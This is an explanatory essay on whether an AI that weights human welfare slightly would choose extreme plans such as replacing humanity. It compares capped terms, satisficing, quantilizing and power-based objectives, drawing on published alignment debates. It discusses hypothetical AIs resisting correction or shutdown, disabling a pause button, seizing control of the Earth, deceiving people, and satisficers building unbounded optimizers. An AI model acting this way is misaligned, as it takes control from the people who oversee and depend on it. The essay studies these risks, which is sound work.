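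OpenAI could also act on what it learned, because it had kept the old version and GPT-4o could not prevent the switch back to it. An AI that really valued W might not want people to make such a switch, and one that controlled most of the Earth could prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI's willingness to accept corrections matters more in practice than an accurate picture of human values, and that this willingness would be hard to preserve as the AI became more capable.

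*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes addressing this problem by training agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent would have no preference about how long it keeps running, so it would not have that reason to resist being switched off. If this worked in very capable systems, people could safely discover a bad target by trial and error, as OpenAI did.

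They would still have to make the right correction. The programmers in Arbital's fable ruled out tickling but left the AI wanting smiles. Arbital warns that developers who fix a series of small failures like this may wrongly conclude they have solved the underlying problem. The time available for a correction also depends on the plan. People could stop taking a mood drug, and somebody might be able to switch off the electrodes in plan E, but plan F would leave no humans to restore.

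## Does a small weight on human welfare mean weak optimization of it?

An AI could optimize human welfare hard enough to end up at something like permanent artificial bliss, even if welfare were only a minor concern among its many goals. Caring little about something is different from optimizing it weakly. For example, someone who gives only £5 a year to charity can still spend a whole evening finding the charity that does the most with £5.

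The weight of a welfare term is how much it counts relative to the AI's other goals, like the donor's willingness to part with money. The resources it receives are what the AI gives up for it, like the donor's £5. The search is how thoroughly the AI looks for the highest-scoring plan, like the donor's evening of research. A small weight tends to keep the resources small, but it may not affect the search.

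### Trading welfare against other goals

Suppose an AI scores each of the six plans at e × W − cost, where e is the weight of its welfare term, and picks the plan with the highest score. Leaving people alone (A) scores 50e, and replacing them with contented minds (F) scores 100e − 1. The AI therefore picks A if e is below 0.02 and F if e is above it. It never picks the plan that ends disease and poverty (B) or the one that also improves education and work (C), because F has a higher W and a lower cost than either. An AI with a weight of 0.03 replaces people just as one with a weight of 3,000 does, and at the same cost of 1.

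If the AI scores the plans by V instead, which is what people themselves would value, its choices look completely different.

| Weight e | AI that uses W | AI that uses V |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.02 | A. Leave people alone | A. Leave people alone |
| 0.02 to 1 | F. Replace humans | A. Leave people alone |
| 1 to 1.25 | F. Replace humans | D. Mood drug |
| 1.25 to 6 | F. Replace humans | B. End disease and poverty |
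| above 6 | F. Replace humans | C. Also improve education, work and company |

In this example, the standard matters far more than the weight. With V, the weight determines how much the AI does for people. The AI gives them the mood drug only in a narrow range of weights, because the drug is cheap and people mildly prefer it to being left alone. With W, the weight determines only whether the AI interferes at all.

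That depends on F needing few resources. If D, E and F each took 200 units, an AI that used W would leave people alone up to a weight of 1.5, then pick B, then C from a weight of 3, and F only above 7. A modest weight would then keep the AI's care ordinary, because the extremes would take more resources than their gain in W justified. This could happen if W had no ceiling and a very high score required, say, filling a galaxy with happy minds. Even then, a small weight would mostly limit how many minds the AI made. The AI would still favor whatever produced the most contentment per unit of resources, which is probably not ordinary human lives.

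The example also assumes that leaving people alone costs the AI nothing, although it would presumably have other uses for the Earth. Suppose a seventh plan is to clear the Earth of people and use it for something else, with a W of 0 and no cost. If leaving people alone costs 0.25 units, the AI clears the Earth when e is below 0.005, leaves people alone when e is between 0.005 and 0.015, and picks F above that. If leaving people alone costs 0.5 units or more, the AI never chooses it, and goes straight from clearing the Earth to replacing humanity as e rises.

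### How a small weight affects the search

In these calculations, the AI compares every plan. The next table shows what happens if it compares only four plans drawn at random from the usual mix, still scoring them by e × W − cost.

| Weight e | Search | Most likely choice | Chance of E or F | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 draws | A (87%) | 0.1% | 53 |
| 10 | 4 draws | C (55%) | 0.4% | 76 |
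| 0.05 | every plan | F | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | every plan | F | 100% | 0 |

When the search is weak, people are much better off if the AI puts a large weight on their welfare, because it will pay for schools and medicine, but when the search is thorough, the weight makes no difference. Someone who wants mild care from an AI should therefore ask for a large weight and a limited search, if they can get it, rather than a small weight.

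A small weight can weaken the search if searching uses a lot of resources. At a weight of 0.05, the AI gains only 1.5 units by replacing A with F, so it would leave people alone if finding F took more than that. But even when searching takes a lot, the AI is unlikely to choose ordinary improvements. Suppose it already knows about A, B and C but has to search for the other three. It would settle for B only if the search took more than 74 units, which is over twice what ending disease and poverty takes. An AI that had studied brains for some other purpose might already know about F and not need to search.

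Giving the welfare term a small share of the AI's computing power does not limit the search much either. If an AI searches by examining plans one at a time, cutting the number it examines to a trillionth reduces its optimization by about 40 bits. An AI that could examine 10^24 plans with all its computing power could still examine 10^12 with a trillionth of it. That is about 40 bits of optimization, and reaching F takes only 13.3 bits.

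### A trillionth of the Sun

A tiny share of a very large amount can still be a lot. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. A trillionth of the Sun's output is therefore about twenty times humanity's present energy use, or nearly 50 kilowatts per person. An AI that used this much energy for people in the way they wanted could make them very rich by today's standards.

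However, leaving the Earth as it is would not be enough. An AI that enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would also have to leave a gap for the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (also posted as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*) puts this share at about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares giving it up to Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, giving away $77.18 on request, which he says Arnault would not do. He expects the same refusal from superintelligences that "don't care about you". This argument is about AIs with no welfare term, and a donor who cared even slightly might well send the $77.18.

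But the figures suggest that leaving people alone could be one of the more energy-intensive ways to care for them. An AI willing to use a trillionth of the Sun's output for human welfare could not leave the Earth its natural sunlight, but it could keep everybody alive in an artificial habitat, and it could run contented minds on much less. So it is not far-fetched that leaving people alone would take too much energy for the AI ever to choose it, as in the example, at least while the AI has only one star.

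Paul Christiano, who is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about small amounts of care, describes an agent's kindness in several ways. It can be the share of its resources that the agent would spend on helping weaker beings get what they want, or the weight it gives that goal relative to others. If we picture the agent as an economy of smaller agents, it can also be the fraction of them that are kind. These descriptions can imply different behavior. In the six-plan example, an AI that uses V with a weight of 0.5 spends nothing on people, but a kind sub-agent that owned 30 units and could spend them only on people would end disease and poverty. A sub-agent that used W would need only one unit to bring about F.

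### The case for a little kindness

Christiano set out these ideas in a long exchange under Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Soares argues there that the wish for all kinds of minds to flourish is a human value, which an AI will not share unless somebody works out how to instill it. Christiano did not dispute this, but he objected to the suggestion that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms.

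He argued that humans care slightly about weaker creatures, including whether actual cows get what the cows want and not only whether cows exist. He guessed that humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak beings existed. Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to him about 90% confident that an AI's kindness would be less than one part in a trillion, and he asked why it would be a million times weaker than human kindness. A mind with many messy preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind, and hardly anything selects against a preference that small.

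One objection is that humans single out kindness as a trait an AI might have only because they happen to be kind themselves. Christiano answers that any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind. Humans might wonder whether an AI would like art only because they like art themselves, but they would ask about kindness even if they were not kind.

He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, partly because an AI could have strong preferences that conflict with human survival. He disputes the claim that AIs would kill people out of near-total indifference.

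A commenter on the post doubts that even humans are a good example. People can care about an animal's suffering without caring whether it continues to exist. This commenter, for instance, loathes factory farming and would spend a large fraction of their own resources to end it, but would not mind a future without any chickens.

### Many versions of kindness

Soares agreed that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that an AI would satisfy them in that way. He called what Christiano was describing "pseudokindness", because he thought "kindness" carried too many assumptions, and he argued that most versions of it would be bad for people.

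An AI might satisfy the preferences people state, those their actions reveal, or those they would have after much more thought. These can lead to very different lives. Babies are a hard case because an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Soares accepts that the AI could work out how humans would answer such questions, but he doubts that its version of pseudokindness would depend on those answers.

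Soares also argued that an agent with a small preference for X may spend nothing on X if the same money can buy something similar that it likes better. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could instead satisfy them in a way that eventually led to the fish "learning the meaning of friendship". He took this as a sign that humans are not pseudokind in Christiano's sense, because they want to influence what other creatures become as well as help them.

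This argument holds even if the AI has exactly the right standard. Suppose it gives V a weight of 0.02 but also likes minds of a certain kind, and creating them in plan F is worth 3 extra units to it. Leaving people alone scores 1, and F scores 3 − 1 = 2, so the AI replaces humanity. At a weight above 0.04, it would leave people alone. The outcome here depends on how the welfare term compares with the AI's other preferences about the same people, not with everything else it wants.

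Another commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness would not also have a trillionth part of some crueller human preference, such as enjoying power over others. If it did, the commenter might prefer a quick death to whatever the AI did with that mix of desires. Christiano replied that this was entirely plausible and that he had meant only to dispute that an AI wouldn't care about people one way or the other. But the objection makes his argument less reassuring, because if messy minds tend to pick up tiny preferences, they could pick up nasty ones too.

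### Would the AI stop when people objected?

Christiano thinks Soares makes kindness sound much more fragile than it is, because ordinary people try something else when the person they are helping really dislikes the help. He accepts that some utilitarians might "help" people in a way that most people would consider as bad as murder. But he thinks this is unusual, and that most people trying to help would ask first, learn that nobody wanted this, and not do it.

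Suppose the AI in the six-plan example first rules out any plan that people value less than being left alone, which removes E and F, and then maximizes e × W − cost over the remaining four. It leaves people alone if its weight is below about 0.13 and gives them the mood drug if it is higher. Most people would have preferred B or C, but the drug is still a small improvement over being left alone. The AI has the same strange standard as before and searches just as thoroughly, so the veto alone prevents the disaster. The AI can respect a veto without sharing people's values, as long as it finds out what they object to and gives that enough importance.

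Soares imagined a different danger, in which creatures whose preferences are not very consistent endorse every step of a process that leads somewhere they would have rejected at the outset. The route from the mood drug to brain stimulation is like this, since people already taking the drug may well agree to the next step. To prevent this, the AI would have to ask people to approve the whole sequence before the first step, or keep asking what they would have said before it changed them.

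Soares also thinks it would be easy to ruin humans by fulfilling their preferences if they got power before wisdom. Many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and some might commit to them permanently if they could. He therefore suspects that an AI would need to work from people's extrapolated volition, roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. A stray preference in an AI seems unlikely to meet that requirement.

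Christiano replied that attempts to respect someone's preferences often involve autonomy, self-determination and the person's local wishes. He does not think an AI has to extrapolate anyone's volition to avoid an outcome that people consider as bad as death. He and Soares are partly answering different questions. Soares asks whether things would go well by the standards people would reach after long reflection, and Christiano asks whether people would be spared the worst. A veto would quite possibly prevent plan F but leave people free to make terrible mistakes of their own.

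Another participant asked why a kind agent that was afraid of making mistakes would not leave the weaker species alone. This suggestion is a good reply to the worry about giving people too much power too early, since the AI would not have to give them any. But it works only if the AI can leave people alone without giving up too much and does not prefer some alternative.

By the end of the conversation, Soares had moved somewhat toward expecting that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them in a direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's argument might support a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 for this, and said he was not sure where he would end up. He also thought an AI might confine civilization within limits and, inside those limits, give people power before wisdom. This was a concession about human survival, but it brings his view closer to the worry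 about degenerate outcomes, because keeping humans and warping them is close to replacing them with minds built for contentment.

### An improved version of humanity

Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the exchange, expects concepts such as kindness to stop matching what humans mean by them under very strong optimization. He wrote that an AI that cared about something human-like would probably find a "superstimuli-human-ideal" more deserving of its kindness than the people who actually exist. A superstimulus is an exaggerated version of something, and it attracts more strongly than the original. He suggested, very tentatively, that a language model's ideal might be minds much better at producing internet text. He doubts that many such beings would still count as human by his standards.

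Another participant in the discussion accepted that an AI might want superstimulus humans but was willing to bet that they would still be people in the ways that matter. If so, plan F might not deserve a V of 0, since people today might not mind sharing the future with such beings, or even eventually being succeeded by them. But this reply depends on the AI exaggerating the features of humans that people care about, and it might exaggerate something else, as in Habryka's example of internet text. The reply also doesn't address what would happen to the people who already exist.

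Christiano doubted that humans would give up 99% of their kindness toward existing beings if they had time to reflect. Habryka answered that he expected ideas like "existing", "weak" and "preference" to change as minds understood the world better, not that people would decide to be less kind. He compared this to how modern people no longer care about pleasing the gods in the way their ancestors did. Different minds might revise these ideas differently, and he was not sure he would agree even with other humans about the result.

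Another commenter argued that an agent would not start a process if it could predict that the results would horrify it, so an AI that began with a little kindness would try to end up with something recognizably kind. Habryka agreed that the AI wouldn't be horrified by its own conclusions, but thought that he would be. An AI that checks each revision of its values against its current standard will tend to protect W, which protects V only to the extent that W already resembles V.

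### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Soares repeated much of this argument in the 2025 online companion to If Anyone Builds It. They point out that, unlike partly human-like values, complete human values with a low weight would become the main influence on the AI's choices once it had satisfied its other preferences.

The six plans show why this difference matters. Suppose the AI becomes so rich that each unit of resources matters to it only a thousandth as much as before. If it uses V, it will end disease and poverty at a weight of 0.00125 instead of 1.25. So with the right standard, even a very small weight would be enough once the AI's other goals were nearly satisfied. If it uses W, its greater wealth only makes it turn to plan F at a weight of 0.00002 instead of 0.02. If the AI had goals it could never satisfy, such as making as many copies of something as possible, getting richer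 might not help people, whichever standard it used.

Their new examples also include ways an AI might leave people alone and still harm them. It could scan everyone's brain to save space, put the copies in a simulated world and never interfere again. The first copies to master that world might then rule it until the stars burned out. An AI could also separate people so that they couldn't kill each other and give each of them a limited supply of wishes, and most of them would use the wishes in ways that ruined their own minds or lives. In both cases the AI respects some human freedom, and the harm comes from what people do with the powers it gives them. Christiano's kind helper would presumably ask people before scanning them, but it might not foresee that some of the copies would become dictators.

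Yudkowsky and Soares think it should be possible in principle to give an AI a goal that refers to humans and to whatever humans are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser, without a complete list of human desires and a weight for each. This goal is quite close to Christiano's consultative kindness. But they consider it a narrow target, because the AI would need the right idea of "humanity" and of "trying to do", and they don't believe present training methods could instil such a goal reliably. They also expect most small preferences of this kind not to survive once the AI began to modify itself.

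### What each side would need to show

The long lists of ways to care badly do not show that an AI is likely to care in one of those ways. A doctor could harm a patient in fifty ways, but most doctors don't, because something makes good outcomes much more common than their share of the possibilities. Soares and Yudkowsky would need to show either that nothing similar makes consultative kindness common among AIs that care at all, or that such kindness would usually be outweighed by an AI's other preferences about people, as in the example with a taste for certain minds.

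Christiano would need to show that caring about others tends to come with a willingness to stop when they object, even in nonhuman minds. His evidence comes mainly from humans, and it is mixed. People listen to objections from those they want to help, but they seldom let animals decide how humans treat them, and Christiano's thought experiment is about aliens who can express their wishes clearly. Whether training on human data would produce that willingness in an AI is a separate question. He would also need the AI to consult people as they are now, before any treatment has changed their answers.

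An experiment could test part of this by asking an AI to help someone who objects to the help the AI rates most highly, in a setting where the AI would lose nothing by ignoring the objection. Christiano's account suggests that an AI with some real kindness would usually stop. If AIs often overrode the objection, that would be evidence against his account. If they stopped, Soares and Yudkowsky could still reply that an AI's good behaviour when it has few options is weak evidence of what it would do once it could change the person's mind.

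## Would a capped welfare term or a "good enough" rule prevent extremes?

Capping the welfare term changes what an AI values, and it might stop the AI short of extreme plans because the AI gains nothing from welfare beyond a certain level. A "good enough" rule might also stop it, but changes only how the AI chooses. The AI accepts any plan that is good enough and doesn't look for the best one.

### Diminishing returns

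Suppose an AI's welfare term grows with the logarithm of W, so that each extra point of W counts for less. Replacing humans with contented minds (F) still ranks first, because the logarithm of 100 is larger than the logarithm of 99. Any formula that always rises with W keeps the plans in the same order. An AI that cared only about welfare and was sure of the results would therefore make the same choice as before.

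Counting the cost doesn't change much in this example either. F still beats plans B to E, and only its comparison with leaving people alone (A) shifts. If the logarithm is rescaled so that F still scores 100, the weight above which the AI replaces people rises from 0.02 to 0.066.

Diminishing returns matter more when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the AI can have C, with its better schools and company, for certain, or attempt F with a 65% chance of success and have to leave people alone if it fails. The attempt has an average W of 82.5, higher than C's, so an AI that maximizes the average of W attempts F. An AI that maximizes the average logarithm of W chooses C. Both would choose F if it were certain to succeed.

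Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organization Forethought, bases a safety proposal on this effect in an interview with Rob Wiblin. He gives the example of an AI that values each extra dollar equally and has a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth about a quadrillion dollars. People would have to offer it $500 trillion to give up the attempt. An AI that was strongly risk-averse about resources might accept far less, so MacAskill wants developers to try to train AIs to be risk-averse in this way. His proposal is for fairly early systems that might fail to take over, not for a superintelligence that would be certain to succeed.

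### A cap on welfare

A cap is stricter than diminishing returns because the welfare term stops rising altogether. The table compares a cap at 80 with a set point of 80, which also penalizes the AI for every point above 80.

| Plan | W | Capped at 80 | Set point of 80 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Leave people alone | 50 | 50 | −30 | 0 |
| B. End disease and poverty | 70 | 70 | −10 | 30 |
| C. Also improve education, work and company | 80 | 80 | 0 | 60 |
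| D. Mood drug | 88 | 80 | −8 | 5 |
| E. Permanent stimulation | 99 | 80 | −19 | 3 |
| F. Replace humans | 100 | 80 | −20 | 1 |

With the cap, C, D, E and F tie. The AI no longer has reason to prefer F for its W, but F uses the fewest resources of the four, so an AI with other uses for them still picks F whenever the weight is above 0.033.

A cap at 50, which is where people are now, works better. All six plans then score 50, and the AI leaves people alone because that takes the least. It would still prefer this to F if leaving people alone took anything less than 1 unit, the amount F takes. Without a cap, the AI never left people alone once that took 0.5 units or more. A low cap can make an AI better at protecting people, but an AI with this cap would never cure a disease.

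Caps work well when the harm comes from too much of something. In the earlier example of pleasure, where people value a life at p − p²/100, a cap at p = 20 would stop the AI at a value of 16, over three times that of the best life anyone has had and well before more pleasure does harm. A cap on total contentment would also remove the reason to fill a galaxy with small happy minds. But a cap gives the AI no reason to care how it reaches the capped amount, so it does little against causal Goodhart.

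### Chasing certainty

Capping the welfare term doesn't necessarily limit how much effort an AI puts into it. Arbital's *Mild optimization* illustrates this with an AI that gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Painting a second car adds nothing, but the AI can never be quite sure that the first is pink. It prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, and if it can always raise the chance a little by spending more energy, it will use all the energy it can get. Another Arbital entry describes an AI that only has to put four buckets of water in a cauldron. It uses copies of itself to flood the room, in case one of them breaks down or somebody removes some water.

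The same reasoning has unpleasant results for human welfare, because ordinary lives are hard to guarantee. Suppose an AI gets the full value of its welfare term if W stays at 80 or more, and nothing if W falls below that. C might succeed 99% of the time, since schools close and friends quarrel, while F, with its minds built for contentment, might succeed 99.9999% of the time. The AI then prefers F even if both plans take the same resources. If it had to keep the existing humans, it might confine them to keep anything from going wrong.

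Competing goals can limit this. Suppose the welfare term is worth 800 units, and each extra nine in the probability of success (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) uses resources worth 1 unit to the AI's other goals. Going from 99% to 99.9% is worth 7.2 units, but going to 99.99% adds only 0.72, so the AI stops at 99.9%. An AI with no other goals would have no reason to stop. If the AI had so many resources that those needed for each nine mattered only a thousandth as much, it would add three more nines. Giving the welfare term a small weight helps here, unlike in the choice between plans.

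### Set points

A set point looks more promising than a cap because it penalizes too much welfare as heavily as too little. If the AI ignores costs, it picks C, the plan that people like best. If it counts costs, it leaves people alone when the weight on their welfare is below 0.1, replaces them between 0.1 and 0.33, gives them the mood drug between 0.33 and about 6.9, and picks C above that. As with a limited search, people do better here if the AI gives their welfare a large weight.

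This result depends on the table having only one plan that scores 80. An AI that can stimulate pleasure centres to a score of 99 can presumably turn down the current until W is 80. If this milder stimulation takes 3 units, as plan E does, it ties with C on welfare and takes 57 fewer units. The AI then chooses it at every weight above 0.1, and people still spend their lives on electrodes, with less pleasure.

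Even if C required no resources, the AI might prefer the electrodes because they keep W steady. Suppose W under C is 75 half the time and 85 the other half. Its average is 80, but it is always 5 points off target, while a regulated current could keep W at 80 permanently. A set point therefore gives the AI a reason to remove the ups and downs from people's lives.

### A limit on each kind of experience

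The caps discussed so far apply to a single total. In a draft that grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, MacAskill proposes limiting how much each kind of good experience can contribute. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) presents this as a theory of what makes a future good, not as a design for an AI. MacAskill objects that under nearly all existing theories, the best possible future consists of endless copies of whichever life produces the most welfare from given resources.

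He imagines all possible kinds of experience as a landscape, with similar kinds close together. Every good experience adds light at its own place and, to a lesser extent, nearby. Each place has a limit on how bright it can get, so a second similar experience adds less than the first. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences minus a total calculated the same way for bad ones.

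MacAskill's toy version has nine cells in a square. A cell that receives an amount x has brightness x/(x + 1). An experience spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and all the cells that touch it, except that barely good experiences light only the central cell. If one kind of experience in the middle of an edge supplies 60 units of welfare, they reach six cells and produce a value of 5.5. Ten times as much of that experience raises the value only to 5.9. Spreading the original 60 units evenly over the eight outer kinds produces 7.7.

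An AI whose W had this form would not fill the universe with copies of one ecstatic moment. It would also be less inclined to risk everything on a tiny chance of an enormous success, because the total has an upper limit. But it could still keep trying to raise the probability of reaching that limit, since capping the value doesn't make the AI indifferent to its chances of getting it.

The theory gives much less reason to reject permanent bliss on Earth. MacAskill wants value to grow almost in proportion to welfare until there are huge numbers of near-copies, and in one of his examples value reaches half its limit only after trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. If eight billion people had the same blissful experience every second for a billion years, there would be about 2.5 × 10²⁶ copies. If the toy formula is extended to this scale, repetition would reduce the value by less than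 a billionth.

At larger scales the AI would aim for varied bliss, which it could provide with many different artificial minds. MacAskill leans toward counting experiences rather than whole lives, so it wouldn't matter who had the experiences or whether anyone had agreed to be replaced. Plan F could score very well if the new minds were varied enough.

Limiting how far bad experiences can lower the total value causes a separate problem, which MacAskill considers the strongest objection to his view. If a great deal of similar suffering already exists, adding more barely lowers the total, so it can be worthwhile for the sake of one slightly good life. Removing the limit avoids this, but then a tiny chance of vast suffering can outweigh a nearly certain utopia. Anyone deciding whether to put a floor under a welfare term faces the same choice.

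### Accepting what is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. He was describing people, who seldom have the time or knowledge to compare every option. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that meets it.

An AI that satisficed in this way might serve people quite well. If it considered plans one at a time from the usual mix and stopped at the first with a W of at least 80, it would look at five plans on average. It would pick C 94.5% of the time and a degenerate plan (E or F) about 0.5% of the time. But these results depend on the mix. With the altered mix from earlier, in which half of all plans are versions of E or F, it would pick one of them 83% of the time.

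Many discussions of AI use a simpler definition that leaves out the search. The agent sets a threshold for expected utility and accepts any plan that passes. With a threshold of 80, four of the six plans pass, so a random choice among them is degenerate half the time. Lowering the threshold to 50 only reduces that chance to a third, and raising it to 90 leaves only E and F.

The rule permits a mild plan but doesn't require one. It also doesn't specify how to choose among the plans that pass, and a sensible-looking tie-breaker can undo the benefit. An AI that broke ties by saving resources would always pick F, as it did with the capped term.

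### Why a satisficer may not remain one

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, has argued that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer. Arbital explains why the "good enough" rule allows this. If the rule requires an expected utility of at least 0.95, and turning itself into a maximizer would yield 0.99999999, the AI can accept that plan. It can also accept a plan to build a separate maximizer to do the work.

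Arbital calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer that examines its own way of thinking would accept it, but would also accept many others. It could build another satisficer or something that optimizes without limit.

A satisficer with an easy task is indifferent to becoming a maximizer, so what it does depends on how it picks among acceptable plans. Suppose that, besides C, D, E and F, the AI in the example thinks of ten ways to build a maximizer of W and hand over control. All ten lead to F, so 12 of its 14 acceptable plans now have degenerate results. When the threshold is hard to reach, the AI also has a reason to prefer building a better optimizer, because that may be the easiest way to reach it.

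Forbidding an AI to modify itself would not be enough to prevent extremes, because it could still build another AI to do its optimizing, as a clever person might to avoid hard work. Arbital points out that an agent adds a little optimization to the world whenever it installs something like a thermostat, and that in many steps of its own thinking, taking the best option is as easy as taking a random good one. Arbital would therefore count the optimizing done by anything an AI creates as the AI's own, but nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

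### Power-seeking without maximizing

A satisficer might also seize control of the Earth before it chooses a plan for people. The usual argument that AIs would seek power is about maximizers, which benefit from keeping their options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to many other kinds of agent.

One example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. The player can turn left and die, or turn right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximizer dies in two of the six possible orders and survives in the other four. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's turns each order that leads to death into one that leads to survival.

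Turner and Tadepalli call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its settings like this redirects its choices. Their theorem applies when each setting that favours the smaller set of outcomes has n such variants that favour the larger set, and no two of those settings share a variant. They prove that at least n times as many variants then favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The theorem doesn't require the agent to choose well. It even covers an agent that picks outcomes at random, though not one that always turns left whatever its settings.

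A satisficer fits the pattern too. If it picks at random from the outcomes worth at least 5, it is certain to survive in two of the six orders and has an even chance in the other four, so it never favours death. Staying alive counts as power here because it leaves more outcomes within reach. Control of the Earth would do the same for an AI on a much larger scale.

However, the theorem counts every rearrangement of the utilities equally and doesn't show how likely training is to produce any of them. A welfare term learned from human examples would hardly be a random rearrangement, and if its threshold were 50, leaving people alone would already be good enough. Even so, if one acceptable plan leaves people in charge and a thousand do not, an AI that picks among them at random will probably take control.

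### Aiming for a target

One response to these problems is to have the AI aim for a particular amount instead of a minimum. SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, develops such agents and calls their goals aspirations. In the simplest case, the agent must make the expected total of some measure equal a given number, so a plan expected to overshoot fails just as one expected to fall short does.

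The basic algorithm works like this:

1. For every situation and action, the agent calculates the lowest and highest average totals it could still achieve.
2. It gives each available action a target. This is the current target if the action allows it, and otherwise the nearest value that the action does allow.
3. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one and another whose target is no lower.
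4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
5. After acting, it sees what situation it is in and adjusts its target. If the old target lay halfway between the lowest and highest totals for the action, the new one lies halfway between those for the new situation. It then returns to step 2.

In SatisfIA's example, an agent goes shopping for apples. It can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets there in time on only two-thirds of trips. At the market it buys either three apples or six. Suppose its target is an average of three apples and it takes public transport. It can then average anywhere from two to four apples, and three is halfway between them. If it reaches the market, its new target is also halfway, at 4.5 apples, so it tosses a coin to decide whether to buy three or six. Because it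 reaches the market two-thirds of the time, its overall average is three.

SatisfIA proves that the average outcome meets the target if the target is possible and the agent's model of the world is correct. This guarantee covers only the average. The project warns that an agent told to restore the Earth's earlier temperature could randomize between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. In the six-plan example, an AI could achieve an average W of exactly 80 by leaving people alone with 40% probability and replacing them with 60% probability.

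The choice of actions in step 3 protects people, because many combinations meet the target and the agent can take the safer ones. SatisfIA tries several ways of measuring safety, but some don't work as intended. In one example, an agent has a week to collect exactly fourteen apples and can pick at most six a day. A rule meant to keep its targets moderate makes it pick six on each of the first two days. A rule meant to keep each day's harvest moderate makes it do nothing for four days, then rush. Both rules are based on only one step ahead. The project therefore advises against strictly minimizing any such measure and recommends choosing actions at random, with safer ones more likely.

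*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several measures at once. The agent's goal becomes a region, such as ten pieces of fruit for no more than one euro each, and the algorithm guarantees that the averages fall inside it. The region can also limit the probabilities of particular events, so designers could ask for an average W of about 80 and a very low chance that anyone's brain is altered without consent. This would exclude the adjustable electrodes, and the AI would have no reason to push any measure to an extreme. Designers would still have to think of everything that needs a limit.

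One safety criterion Dima and colleagues suggest is staying close to a default way of behaving, such as what humans do in similar tasks. Suppose the adjustable electrodes are as rare among normal plans as plan E. An AI that chose between the electrodes and plan C in proportion to how common each was would pick C 99.5% of the time. Like quantilizers, this method relies on the range of normal options, not on the target.

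Aspirations leave some of the satisficer's problems unsolved. SatisfIA acknowledges that an agent that never maximizes anything might still cause others to do so, but leaves that question outside its current scope. The project also assumes that people write the decision algorithm rather than letting it emerge from training, which rules out using one large neural network to make the decisions. An AI that learned to care about people during training would not come with such an algorithm.

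### Human power instead of human welfare

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an AI should increase people's ability to achieve whatever they might want, rather than their welfare. The AI considers a wide range of possible goals and estimates how likely a person would be to achieve each one if they tried, without guessing which goals the person actually has.

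For each person, the AI squares these probabilities and adds the squares to get a number X. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has an X of 1, because squaring gives more weight to reliable options. The person's power is the logarithm of X to base 2, so a choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit.

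The AI adds up −1/X for everyone, then adjusts the total to discourage trading present power against future power. Using −1/X limits how much any one person can contribute. Cutting one person from two options to one lowers the sum by 0.5. Giving a million options to another person who already has two raises it by slightly less than 0.5, so the AI can never justify taking away one person's last real choice by giving such a person more options.

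The measure deals well with the two outcomes people fear most from a welfare term. A person under permanent stimulation can achieve almost nothing, so plan E would score badly. Making people content by redesigning them to want less wouldn't raise the score, because it depends on what they could achieve if they wanted to.

Other kinds of redesign might raise the total. The AI's estimate includes how well people reason, and Heitzig and Potham want the AI to have a reason to improve people's thinking. It could teach them, but it could also rebuild them as flawless planners. Everyone contributes a negative number, so if the AI could affect who is counted, it could raise the total by reducing the number of people. Heitzig and Potham mention population ethics and who counts as human as possible problems in very large settings.

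The evidence so far comes from simple models and one small experiment, in which a robot and a simulated human shared a grid with a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. But in the simple models, the AI might give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them achieve more, or disable its own pause button if it considered itself very useful to them. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for further flaws.

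They also don't want the AI to maximize power fully, in case the measure misses something important, so it chooses actions at random, favouring those with better long-term scores. With the setting from their experiment, it prefers an action that scores −1 to one that scores −2 by 32 to 1. But if some unforeseen trick scored −0.1, the AI would prefer it to the −1 action by 100,000 to 1. This kind of soft maximization protects people from the pursuit of a slightly better score that isn't worth having, but gives them almost no protection from a degenerate plan that scores far better than everything else.

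## Would a quantilizer's care stay close to ordinary improvements?

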